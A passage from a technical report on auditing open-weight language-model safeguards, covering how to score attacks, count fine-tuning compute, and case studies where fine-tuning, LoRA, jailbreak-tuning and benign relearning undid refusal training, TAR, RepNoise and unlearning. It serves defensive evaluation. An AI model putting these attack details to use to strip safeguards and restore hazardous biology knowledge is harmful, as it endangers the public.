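where H is the min-entropy of the secret, or −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. If the secret is a random six-digit code, 100 guesses succeed one time in 10,000. If it is one of 200 equally likely names, they succeed half the time. An attack that wins half the time with a list of 100 is therefore strong evidence of a leak in the first case and no evidence in the second.

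Che, Xu and Yuan also prove an upper limit on any attacker's probability of winning against models trained with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can influence the trained model. The limit is e^ε × κ(m), where a smaller ε means a stricter restriction. With ε = 1, the limit for the six-digit code is about 2.7 in 10,000. Refusal training and most unlearning methods provide no such guarantee, but an auditor can still compare an attack with blind guessing.

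The game also separates the attacker from the auditor, who knows the secret but may use it only to score the result, not to guide the attack. Cooper and colleagues show how breaking this rule can mislead an audit. They searched for a short prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a chosen sentence, and got it to reproduce a remark that a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended. The search had used the sentence to find the prompt, so its success was not evidence that the model had learned the sentence in training.

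For some harmful outputs, an attacker can easily recognise success. Anyone can see whether an image contains nudity, and an attacker can run code to find out whether it works. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often verify phone and credit card numbers through outside sources. In these cases it is reasonable to limit the attacker by number of samples, and the limit can be high.

Laboratory instructions are much harder to check. Suppose an unlearned model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, and its wrong answers look equally plausible. If an audit allows 1,000 attempts and an expert grades the answers, the measured chance of success will be 63%. An attacker who needs a day in the laboratory to test each answer will take about 1,000 days on average to find a correct one. The attacker may be able to shorten this by comparing answers with textbooks, asking another model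 to rank them, or taking the most common answer, though taking the most common answer fails when the correct one is rare.

An audit of hazardous knowledge should report two results. The first is the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, which applies to an attacker who can check every answer. For the second, the testers choose m of the N answers using only tools and information a real attacker would have, and an expert then grades those m.

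### Reporting success as a curve

The auditor should plot the share of requests that succeed against the number of queries allowed, N, at 1, 10, 100 and so on up to the largest number tested, with a separate curve for each attack. The plot should show the range across random seeds and mark any extrapolated part. On an open-weight model, the auditor should base the largest N on the compute the audit allows for inference and the effort needed to check answers. The auditor also needs to report whether N applies to each request or to the whole test, and which sampling settings the testers used.

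An audit should describe the grader in as much detail as the attack, because the grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 1,000 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the random-letter attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 98% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to one grader and 88% according to the other.

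An auditor can limit this problem by having a person read the flagged answers before counting a request as broken. For unlearning, the same plot should include a model that never learned the material, tested with the same prompts, settings and grader. If the two curves rise together, much of the apparent leakage probably comes from guessing or grading errors.

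## How to measure the compute of a fine-tuning attack

Researchers state the size of a fine-tuning attack in training steps, examples, tokens, arithmetic operations, processor-hours or dollars. Steps are the most common unit and the least informative, because one step can take thousands of times as much compute as another. An auditor who wants to compare two safeguards, or to compare an attack with the compute needed to train a new model, has to convert between these units.

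### From steps to operations

The number of tokens an attack processes is

D = steps × batch size × sequence length,

where sequence length is the number of tokens in each example. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token covers two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with P parameters, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Suppose one team fine-tunes a model with 1 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, using four examples of 512 tokens in each step. Another team fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters, also for 1,000 steps, but uses 64 examples of 4,096 tokens in each. The second attack takes about 9,000 times as many operations, because each step uses 16 times as many examples, each example is 8 times as long, and the model is 70 times as large.

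Published attacks differ in the same way. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the attack trains filtered protein models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed. It runs for 5,000 steps, half as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but each step covers 262,144 tokens. The total is 1.31 billion tokens, more than four times as many. (The comparison is loose, since a token of protein sequence isn't equivalent to a token of English.)

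Developers use much larger batches than attackers do. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step of pretraining (the initial training on general text) processed 4.2 million tokens. The whole 10,000-step attack processed about as many tokens as 73 of those steps.

Counting epochs, or passes through the training data, has the same problem. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes a safeguard for image generators that takes two stages of training on a single processor. The first stage took 35 hours for 80 epochs, while the second took 36 hours for 20 because every update included several simulated attacks.

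The rule of six operations overestimates the compute for training low-rank adapters, which takes about a third less work than training all the weights. The rule also leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. The protein study adds 12 × L × s × d operations per token for this part, where L is the number of layers, s the sequence length and d the width of the model. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, this comes to about 8%.

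A larger error can arise with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate the number of operations more than twentyfold. The attacker still needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

### What *Deep Ignorance* tested

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions in the last 50 billion. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test described earlier. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that leaves the options out of the prompt and checks which answer the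 model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Model before any attack | Multiple choice | No options shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filter with classifier review | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The unfiltered model also scores fairly low on the test, so an attack only has to raise a filtered model's score by about 8 to 12 points to match it.

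For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model. The first, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to provoke bad outputs and teaches the model to resist. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, partly because training it took a lot of compute and was hard to get right.

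The attack trained each model on two passes through 24,453 biology papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training safeguards, although Rosati and colleagues dispute how much of that resistance comes from the filter. The filtered models' biology scores also stayed low after equally long training on Wikipedia text, while circuit breaking quickly failed.

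Filtering did little against an attacker who supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract but models with circuit breaking did not, so combining the two safeguards covered more attacks than either alone. However, no model, including those with both safeguards, resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

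That result may overstate the danger, since someone who can find the right passage can often just read it. But limiting compute alone doesn't prevent this attack, because adding an abstract to a prompt takes almost no compute. The auditor therefore has to specify separately whether the attacker can supply documents.

### Budgets in earlier attacks

The table below shows attacks from six of the ten earlier papers that O'Brien and colleagues compiled. They include attacks by Hu and colleagues, who ran the fewest steps, and by Qi and colleagues, who retested TAR. The last column gives the number of steps times the batch size.

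| Attack | Most different examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
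| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The relative length of two attacks depends on the unit. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* is ten times as long as the one by Qi and colleagues when measured in steps, but 2.5 times as long when measured in examples.

The last column is an upper limit, because the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments in the same paper. The table doesn't give the length of the examples, so its figures can't be converted into tokens. At least one major set of attacks is missing. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues reported extensive fine-tuning in 2025 but gave no figures for examples, batches or steps.

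### One attack in five units

With 6.86 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about

6 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The table compares the attack with the pretraining of the same model. The dollar figures use rental prices of $6.88 an hour for the H200 processors used in the attack and $2.95 an hour for the H100s used in pretraining. Both prices are for November 28, 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

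| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% |
| Operations | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ | 2.26 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| GPU-hours | 34 | 15,632 | 0.22% |
| Rental cost | $234 | $46,000 | 0.5% |

A developer could truthfully say that the safeguard withstood an attack 7.6% as long as pretraining, or one 0.06% as large.

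The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the parameters, as above, and the other multiplies the processors' running time by their speed. The two estimates agree only if the auditor knows how much of that speed the training used.

Nvidia lists the same peak for the H100 and H200, 989 trillion operations a second. By the six-operation rule, pretraining ran at about 41% of that peak and the attack at about 10%. At pretraining's efficiency, the attack would have taken less than 9 GPU-hours instead of 34. Small batches probably explain part of the difference, because they make the processor spend more of its time moving data. Pauses to test the model and save copies would add to the difference. An auditor who knew only the 34 GPU-hours and assumed 40%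 efficiency would overestimate the attack's operations almost fourfold.

For pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. That raises the total to 3.14 × 10²² operations. The repeated calculations used processor time but added no training, so six is the better multiplier for comparing attacks.

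Dollars are the easiest unit to understand, but the cost in dollars depends heavily on the provider and the date. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), a provider's own price page, lists an H200 at $4.59 an hour, or $2.29 for capacity the provider can take back at short notice. It gives the large cloud companies' prices as $10.00 to $10.60. The same 34 GPU-hours would cost from $78 to $360 at these rates. The large companies also rent H200s only in groups of eight, so a user who needs two has to pay for eight.

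The price of the same processor also changes quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even on a single date, there may be no agreed price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in the same week as the $2.74 transaction price.

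An audit report should give the token count, batch size, sequence length and number of parameters so that any reader can calculate the number of operations. It should also give the GPU-hours and the type of processor. A dollar figure is useful if it comes with a date and a source.

### Measuring the cost of recovery

An attack's length shows how much training the attacker did, which may be far more than the attack needed. An auditor can instead train the model until it reaches a set score and report how much training that took.

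Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much fine-tuning an attack needs, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest models, the attack needed 1.5 times as many tokens when whole medical documents had been filtered out as it did against RMU, an unlearning method. When individual medical words and phrases had been filtered out instead, it needed 13 times as many tokens as against RMU.

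The paper's best-known figure, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", means that an unfiltered model needs only one seven-thousandth of the pretraining compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. This shows how little medical knowledge the filtered model has at release. It doesn't measure how much compute an attacker needs to restore that knowledge.

*DETER* (2026) also counts the tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model, then divides that count by the number needed to overcome ordinary filtering at the same model size. Its method, which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, took substantially more fine-tuning to overcome than filtering did. This ratio makes safeguards easy to compare, but ten times a small number of tokens may still be small, so the auditor needs to report the token count as well.

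The result is more precise when the auditor tests the model more often. The protein study tested every 500 steps (131 million tokens), so it reports a range between two tests. That schedule would have allowed only two tests before the end of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

Stopping an attack early can make a safeguard look better than it is. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) attacks unlearned models for 100 steps using 100 examples. For Qwen3-8B unlearned with one older method, the attack raised the WMDP-Bio score from 38.9% to 61.0% within 25 steps, close to the original model's 64.8%. With the paper's own method, LOCUS, the score was 58.4% after 100 steps. The paper describes this as substantially suppressed, but it is only about six points below the original model's score, and the attack would cover about 1% of the tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack even if its batches were as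 large. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge eventually returned with every unlearning method it tested, and that the methods differed only in how long this took.

If the model hasn't recovered when the budget runs out, the auditor should report a lower limit, such as "more than 305 million tokens", for that attack.

### Retraining as a ceiling

An attacker who can train an equivalent model from scratch doesn't need to defeat the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to limit their attacker's compute. They assumed that nobody would use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute for an attack, and gave 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* also excludes attackers who train a replacement model, because no safeguard in the weights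 can stop them.

A budget of 500 steps is far smaller than a significant fraction of pretraining compute. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 1% of pretraining compute is enough for about 180,000 steps of the attack. EU regulators use a similar measure to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidelines on the AI Act. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have to be about 600 times larger to reach that threshold.

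The attack took about 2⁶³ operations, as calculated earlier, and pretraining took about 2⁷⁴. A safeguard on this model can therefore never have more than 74 bits of security, compared with the 128 bits usual for modern ciphers. Pretraining a larger model with 10²⁷ operations would raise this limit only to 90 bits, and reaching 128 bits would take about 300 billion times as many operations.

Even this comparison overstates the strength of safeguards, because trying a single cipher key takes many operations. An H100 performed about 2⁴⁹ operations a second during pretraining. At that rate, it would complete 2⁵⁶ operations in about two minutes, but it would take far longer to try all 2⁵⁶ DES keys.

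A high ceiling is also weak evidence that the safeguard is strong. If the developer had trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the ceiling would be 27 times higher, but the attack would not necessarily be harder. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of their pretraining compute. They trained larger models on more data, so the attack didn't necessarily take fewer tokens in total, but the result suggests that the gap between the attack's compute and the ceiling widens with scale.

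### Why the real ceiling is lower

Most of pretraining teaches grammar, general facts and reasoning, which the safeguarded model already has. An attacker needs to add only what the filter took out. In *Deep Ignorance*, the stricter filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main set, as mentioned earlier, and 9.4% from the final phase of training. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and training on all of them would take 8.5% of the original compute.

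Many of the removed documents were harmless, which lowers the cost further. With a more selective setting, the filter removed only 0.9% of the main set and 2% of the final phase, or about 6 billion tokens. Training on that much text would take about 1% of the original compute and cost roughly $480 at current H100 prices. This rough estimate assumes that the selective filter found what the attacker needs and that a model can learn the material as well at the end of training as in the middle. O'Brien and colleagues also chose not to publish the removed documents, so an attacker would have to find similar ones.

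It may be cheaper still to use another model. O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered version alongside the filtered ones so that researchers could compare them, and anyone who wants its knowledge of biology can download it. More generally,

cost of defeating a safeguard ≤ min(cost of retraining, cost of the cheapest substitute),

where the substitute is any other available model that is equally useful for the harmful task, plus the cost of removing its safeguards. If a comparable open-weight model has only refusal training, an expensive safeguard on the new one protects very little.

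A safeguard therefore matters most on a model that is clearly better at the harmful task than any already available, and only until another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard. The cost of retraining also tends to fall as hardware and training methods improve, although hardware rental prices rose in 2026. An audit that uses a substitute model to set the ceiling on the attacker's budget should name that model and the date.

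### Is 10,000 steps enough?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps, the length of their attack, "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the processors, code and expertise to run more. At November's prices, the first 100 steps of their attack cost $2.34 and the remaining 9,900 cost $232. A limit of 500 steps at the same batch size would represent an attacker who sets everything up but stops after spending about $12.

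An auditor therefore can't use the cost of compute to justify a small step limit. The limit has to be based on what a realistic attacker could spend, and for a model of this size even a modest budget allows far more than 10,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to run out of good training data before they run out of money for processors. Their attack had already used every paper in its collection twice, and another 10,000 steps would have used the same papers a third and fourth time. A model may learn less from repeated text than from new text, so doubling the compute without adding data may not double the strength of the attack.

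An auditor can test this by running the attack well past the intended budget and plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the score has levelled off, more compute alone is unlikely to help that attack, but if the score is still rising, the safeguard has only delayed the attack. Running the attack in *Deep Ignorance* for ten times as long would cost about $2,300, or 5% of the cost of pretraining the model.

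## Attack tuning, training data and skill

One training run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $234 in processor rental. That figure excludes the work of collecting 24,453 biology papers, choosing the training settings and preparing the software. An attacker starting from nothing has to do this work too, but one who finds the code and data online can skip most of it. An auditor therefore has to decide how much of this work to count towards the attacker's budget.

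### What a search costs

A fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the number of steps, the batch size, the choice between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters (LoRA), and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin the model or leave the safeguard in place. The search budget limits how many configurations the attacker may try.

Forty full-length runs of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $9,400, or a fifth of the cost of pretraining the model. An attacker can usually pay less by trying settings in short runs and finishing only the promising ones.

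The attacker also needs a way to tell which run worked best. This is easy when the goal is to remove refusals, because anyone can see whether a model refuses. Measuring hazardous biology knowledge requires test questions with reliable answers, and an attacker who can't write them has to find a published test or guess which run was best.

### How the verdict on TAR changed

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR could protect a model through thousands of fine-tuning steps. They first trained Llama 3 8B so that hazardous text produced activations close to random noise. They then trained it for 750 more rounds. In each round, they simulated 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the weights so that the attacked model would still do badly on hazardous text.

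"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against as many as 28 attacks. Different versions of the paper set the attacker's budget at 500 steps or at 1,000 to 5,000, and the attacks ran for 500 steps by default. On WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, TAR models averaged 31% after the attacks in one version and 35% in another. Models unlearned with RMU, an older method, averaged 58% and 65% respectively. TAR also lowered the score on unrelated general-knowledge questions from 67% to 55%.

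In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the attacks on a released TAR model. In the original tests, the model had scored at about the level of guessing after two of these attacks and about 45% after the third. They used the original code and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, the model scored above 60%, close to the 70% that Llama 3 8B scores without TAR.

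Repetition helps an attacker here for the same reason it helps with prompts. If one run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success. An auditor who runs each configuration only once can easily miss an attack that works.

A small change to the settings then made the attack reliable. TAR causes very large weight updates in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably damage the model before it can relearn anything. Qi and colleagues avoided this by raising the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowering it towards the end. They also found that a standard training program produced more consistent attacks than the custom one in the original study.

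This may help explain why TAR did so well in Che and colleagues' tests, where no fine-tuning attack lasted more than 16 steps, too few for a 100-step warm-up.

Averaging the results also hid TAR's failures. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that LoRA largely defeated it, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 28%. An auditor who picked five of the 28 attacks at random would have had only a one-in-three chance of including at least one LoRA attack. Twenty of the 28 also trained on the same dataset, so they were less varied than one might expect from 28 attacks.

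The choice of attacks also depended partly on the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early in the project and added others that had broken intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but an audit also needs attacks that the defence's designers haven't prepared for.

The test format also changed the score of an early TAR model. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when testers compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this weakness but became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

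RepNoise, another defence, had similar problems. The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst results at two of the three learning rates were almost as harmful as those from an undefended model.

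Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that the designers had said their defences could resist. They acknowledge that TAR makes some attack configurations harder and may require more resources from some attackers. However, the more general claim that TAR resists thousands of training steps did not hold, and Kuo and colleagues later weakened TAR without any training.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would have to specify the permitted training methods as well as the number of training steps, and the auditor would have to search thoroughly among those methods.

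### A larger search with TamperBench

*TamperBench* (2026) automates much of this search. It tested nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Six attacks trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless data to imitate accidental safeguard loss, and one altered its internal signals while it was running. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 configurations, using earlier results to choose later ones, for a total of 7,560 trials.

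StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. On every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

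Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with a prompt trick meant to get around refusals, was usually the most effective method. One version averaged 0.84 across the 21 models and was the strongest attack on 14 of them. Ordinary full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker who tunes a basic method well may lose little by not knowing the newest one.

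Larger models were no more resistant to attack in a smaller set of tests. With 30 configurations and only 64 harmful examples, LoRA raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

Among the defended models, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. This was partly because it ignored the required answer format, but a grader that allowed for this still gave it only 24%. The estimate of TAR's benefit depends on which grader scores the harmful answers. A second automatic grader gave TAR an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76, which makes the defence look much more useful.

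*TamperBench* tested only whether models kept refusing. Its results don't show how models trained on filtered data would perform, because an attacker may have to teach those models the missing knowledge.

### The same defences under a weak and a strong attack

*TamperBench* also includes a weakened LoRA attack, because some defences had been designed for weaker attackers. The attack ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. With 16 examples in each batch, for instance, 64 steps would include about 20 harmful examples.

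They searched for the strongest version of this weak attack, then tuned two defences against it. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

They then repeated the search with the full-strength LoRA attack. Every defended model scored at least 0.82, whether or not they had tuned the defence. An auditor who used only the weak attack could have called Booster on Qwen3-8B a near-complete success, even though it gave almost no protection against the strong attack.

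The weak attack could still represent a customer of a fine-tuning service who hides a few harmful examples among harmless ones, or a user who accidentally trains on a little bad data. For an open-weight release, an auditor should use the strong attack's result when assessing malicious attackers.

### Why an attack has to leave a useful model

In the security game described earlier, an attack counts only if the altered model keeps most of its general ability. This rule is called a utility constraint. *TamperBench* limits the loss to a share of the released model's score:

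u(M′) ≥ (1 − δ) × u(M),

where u(M) and u(M′) are the scores before and after the attack and δ is 0.1. A model that starts at 50% must therefore still score at least 45%.

Without this limit, a search can choose an attack that makes a model agree to everything but leaves it unable to give useful help. When the researchers removed the limit, the fine-tuning attack with the highest harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model's answers still earned a high StrongREJECT score, even though the grader is supposed to account for answer quality. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% also raised harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two smaller Qwen models.

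The auditor has to apply the constraint during the search. Suppose the most harmful of 40 runs ruins the model, while the second most harmful leaves it intact. An auditor who picks the most harmful run and then rejects it will record a failed attack, even though the second most harmful run succeeded.

*TamperBench* used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save time. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the constraint allows a drop of 4.5 points. Some runs near the limit will pass or fail because of measurement error, so the auditor should retest them with more questions.

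A test of general ability can also reject an attack that would satisfy a real attacker. Someone who wants help with one laboratory method may not care whether the model can still do algebra. *TamperBench* acknowledges that not every successful attack has to preserve general ability, but requires it partly to stop the attack search from exploiting the harmfulness grader. An auditor should therefore report the best attack with and without this requirement, and check directly whether the harmful answers are useful.

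The constraint compares the attacked model with the defended one, so it doesn't penalise a defence that has already damaged the model. For TAR, an attack has to preserve only 90% of the defended model's 18%. The auditor should report the loss caused by the defence separately. On two Llama models, the defences CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the malicious attacks averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

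### The cost of training data

WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, over 850 times the rental cost of the training run in *Deep Ignorance*. If an attacker needed material of similar quality, data would cost far more than compute. That would fit O'Brien and colleagues' expectation that attackers will run out of data before they run out of money.

The figure is a rough guide to what an attacker would spend. It covers 3,668 test questions as well as training texts, and an attacker may need far fewer questions to compare runs. Attackers can also reuse published material for free. But WMDP's questions test expert knowledge related to weapons rather than the most dangerous details, and finding and checking those details could cost more.

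Attackers can avoid much of this expense if the safeguard has only hidden the knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to recover unlearned material using text that didn't contain it. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related subjects and had a language model write general background paragraphs from those articles. They made sure the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question.

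They then asked the attacked models 70 WMDP questions without showing the answer options. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives average scores for Zephyr 7B, which scored 5.92 before unlearning. In these tests, the researchers used low-rank adapters for the unlearning too.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on background text |
|---|---|---|
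| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The scores don't measure how much dangerous knowledge came back, because the judge rated the answers' quality and relevance, not their correctness. At least some of the unlearned models' answers were close to gibberish, so the scores may have improved partly because the models were writing coherent sentences again.

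A simpler experiment shows how relearning can work. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists until it no longer produced that pair. When they next trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" again. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also brought back "Mark".

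The strength of that link mattered. After 17 steps of relearning, the pair came back in every test when the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests when they had contained it three times, and never when they had contained it once. The choice of relearning text mattered too:

| Text used for relearning | Tests in which "Anthony Mark" came back |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
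| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Related text clearly worked best here, but a shared subject may not be the main reason. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* finds that similar sentence structure matters more than subject matter, which plays only a limited role. Unlearning with more varied sentence structures made the forgotten material harder to bring back. An auditor should therefore try both text on the same subject as the forgotten material and harmless text with similar sentence structure.

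Using relearning, Hu and colleagues recovered more than 70% of hidden keywords after light unlearning but fewer after heavier unlearning. In one set of tests, success fell when they trained for more than 40 steps, so a larger compute budget can make a particular attack less effective. Relearning easily restored the performance of models unlearned with RMU on multiple-choice questions, but not on sentence completion. The attack on RMU also worked much better when the attacker knew which layer the method had changed.

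Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data also weakened TAR and RepNoise. When they trained a TAR model on the biology text TAR's designers had used to preserve legitimate knowledge, its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. Training a RepNoise model on 100 harmless question-and-answer examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

The data an attacker needs depends on the safeguard. A small collection of ordinary text may be enough to undo refusal training or unlearning that hides knowledge. If careful filtering has kept the knowledge out of the model, harmless text cannot restore it, and the attacker has to find the missing material. An audit of a filtered model should include that search in the attacker's budget, while an audit of an unlearned model should first test whether ordinary text is enough.

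### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

Fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as reveal it. Deeb and Roger separate the two effects by splitting the unlearned facts into a set T, which the attacker trains on, and a set V, which the auditor keeps for testing. Knowing the facts in T must not help anyone guess those in V.

Dates work well for testing whether a model still has information that a mitigation was meant to remove. For example, knowing when a war began doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If training on the war's date makes the model answer the World Health Organization question correctly, the model probably still had that information.

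Deeb and Roger used five groups of 157 facts, training on four and testing on the fifth. Besides dates, they used general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. They trained the original model in the same way and measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T) / (accuracy of the original model on V after training on T).

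The 88% figure mentioned earlier is the lower limit of this rate for knowledge from pretraining. It applies to every unlearning method tested, provided that unlearning cut accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even much stronger unlearning often left knowledge that the attack could recover.

The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it includes correct guesses, and guessing alone scores about 25% on these questions. If the original model scores 70%, a model that has forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 36%. In that case, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still strong evidence that unlearning left most of the knowledge in place.

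Results differed for invented facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years and then made it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35%, roughly chance level, for two of the three methods, but remained high for RMU. This evidence comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that safeguards may look too strong in audits that add invented facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. Auditors should also test knowledge from pretraining.

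Deeb and Roger also tested whether their attack could recover facts they had hidden in a model themselves. They taught a model random birthdays in its first layers, then trained only its later layers to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of training. They also broke RepNoise after a longer search through learning rates and training times.

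A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on some facts might not reveal the rest. The method doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on one task helps with others. For a skill, an auditor can instead compare the attacked model with one that never learned the material.

Both kinds of result belong in an audit of unlearning. The split between T and V shows whether the method removed the knowledge and also represents an attacker who has only some of the facts. An attack using all the available data shows how dangerous the model could become, whatever the source of its knowledge.

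### Skill, tools and sharing

Finding the weakness in TAR required people who could read a training curve, notice unusually large updates and design an attack that avoided them. Repeating the attack takes much less skill now that their paper explains what to change.

Published tools further reduce the skill an attacker needs. *TamperBench* is open-source and can run a chosen set of attacks, search through their settings and score the results with one script. It is meant for developers and auditors, but attackers can use it too. Qi and colleagues succeeded with a standard training program, which also suggests that a capable attacker doesn't need to write unusual software.

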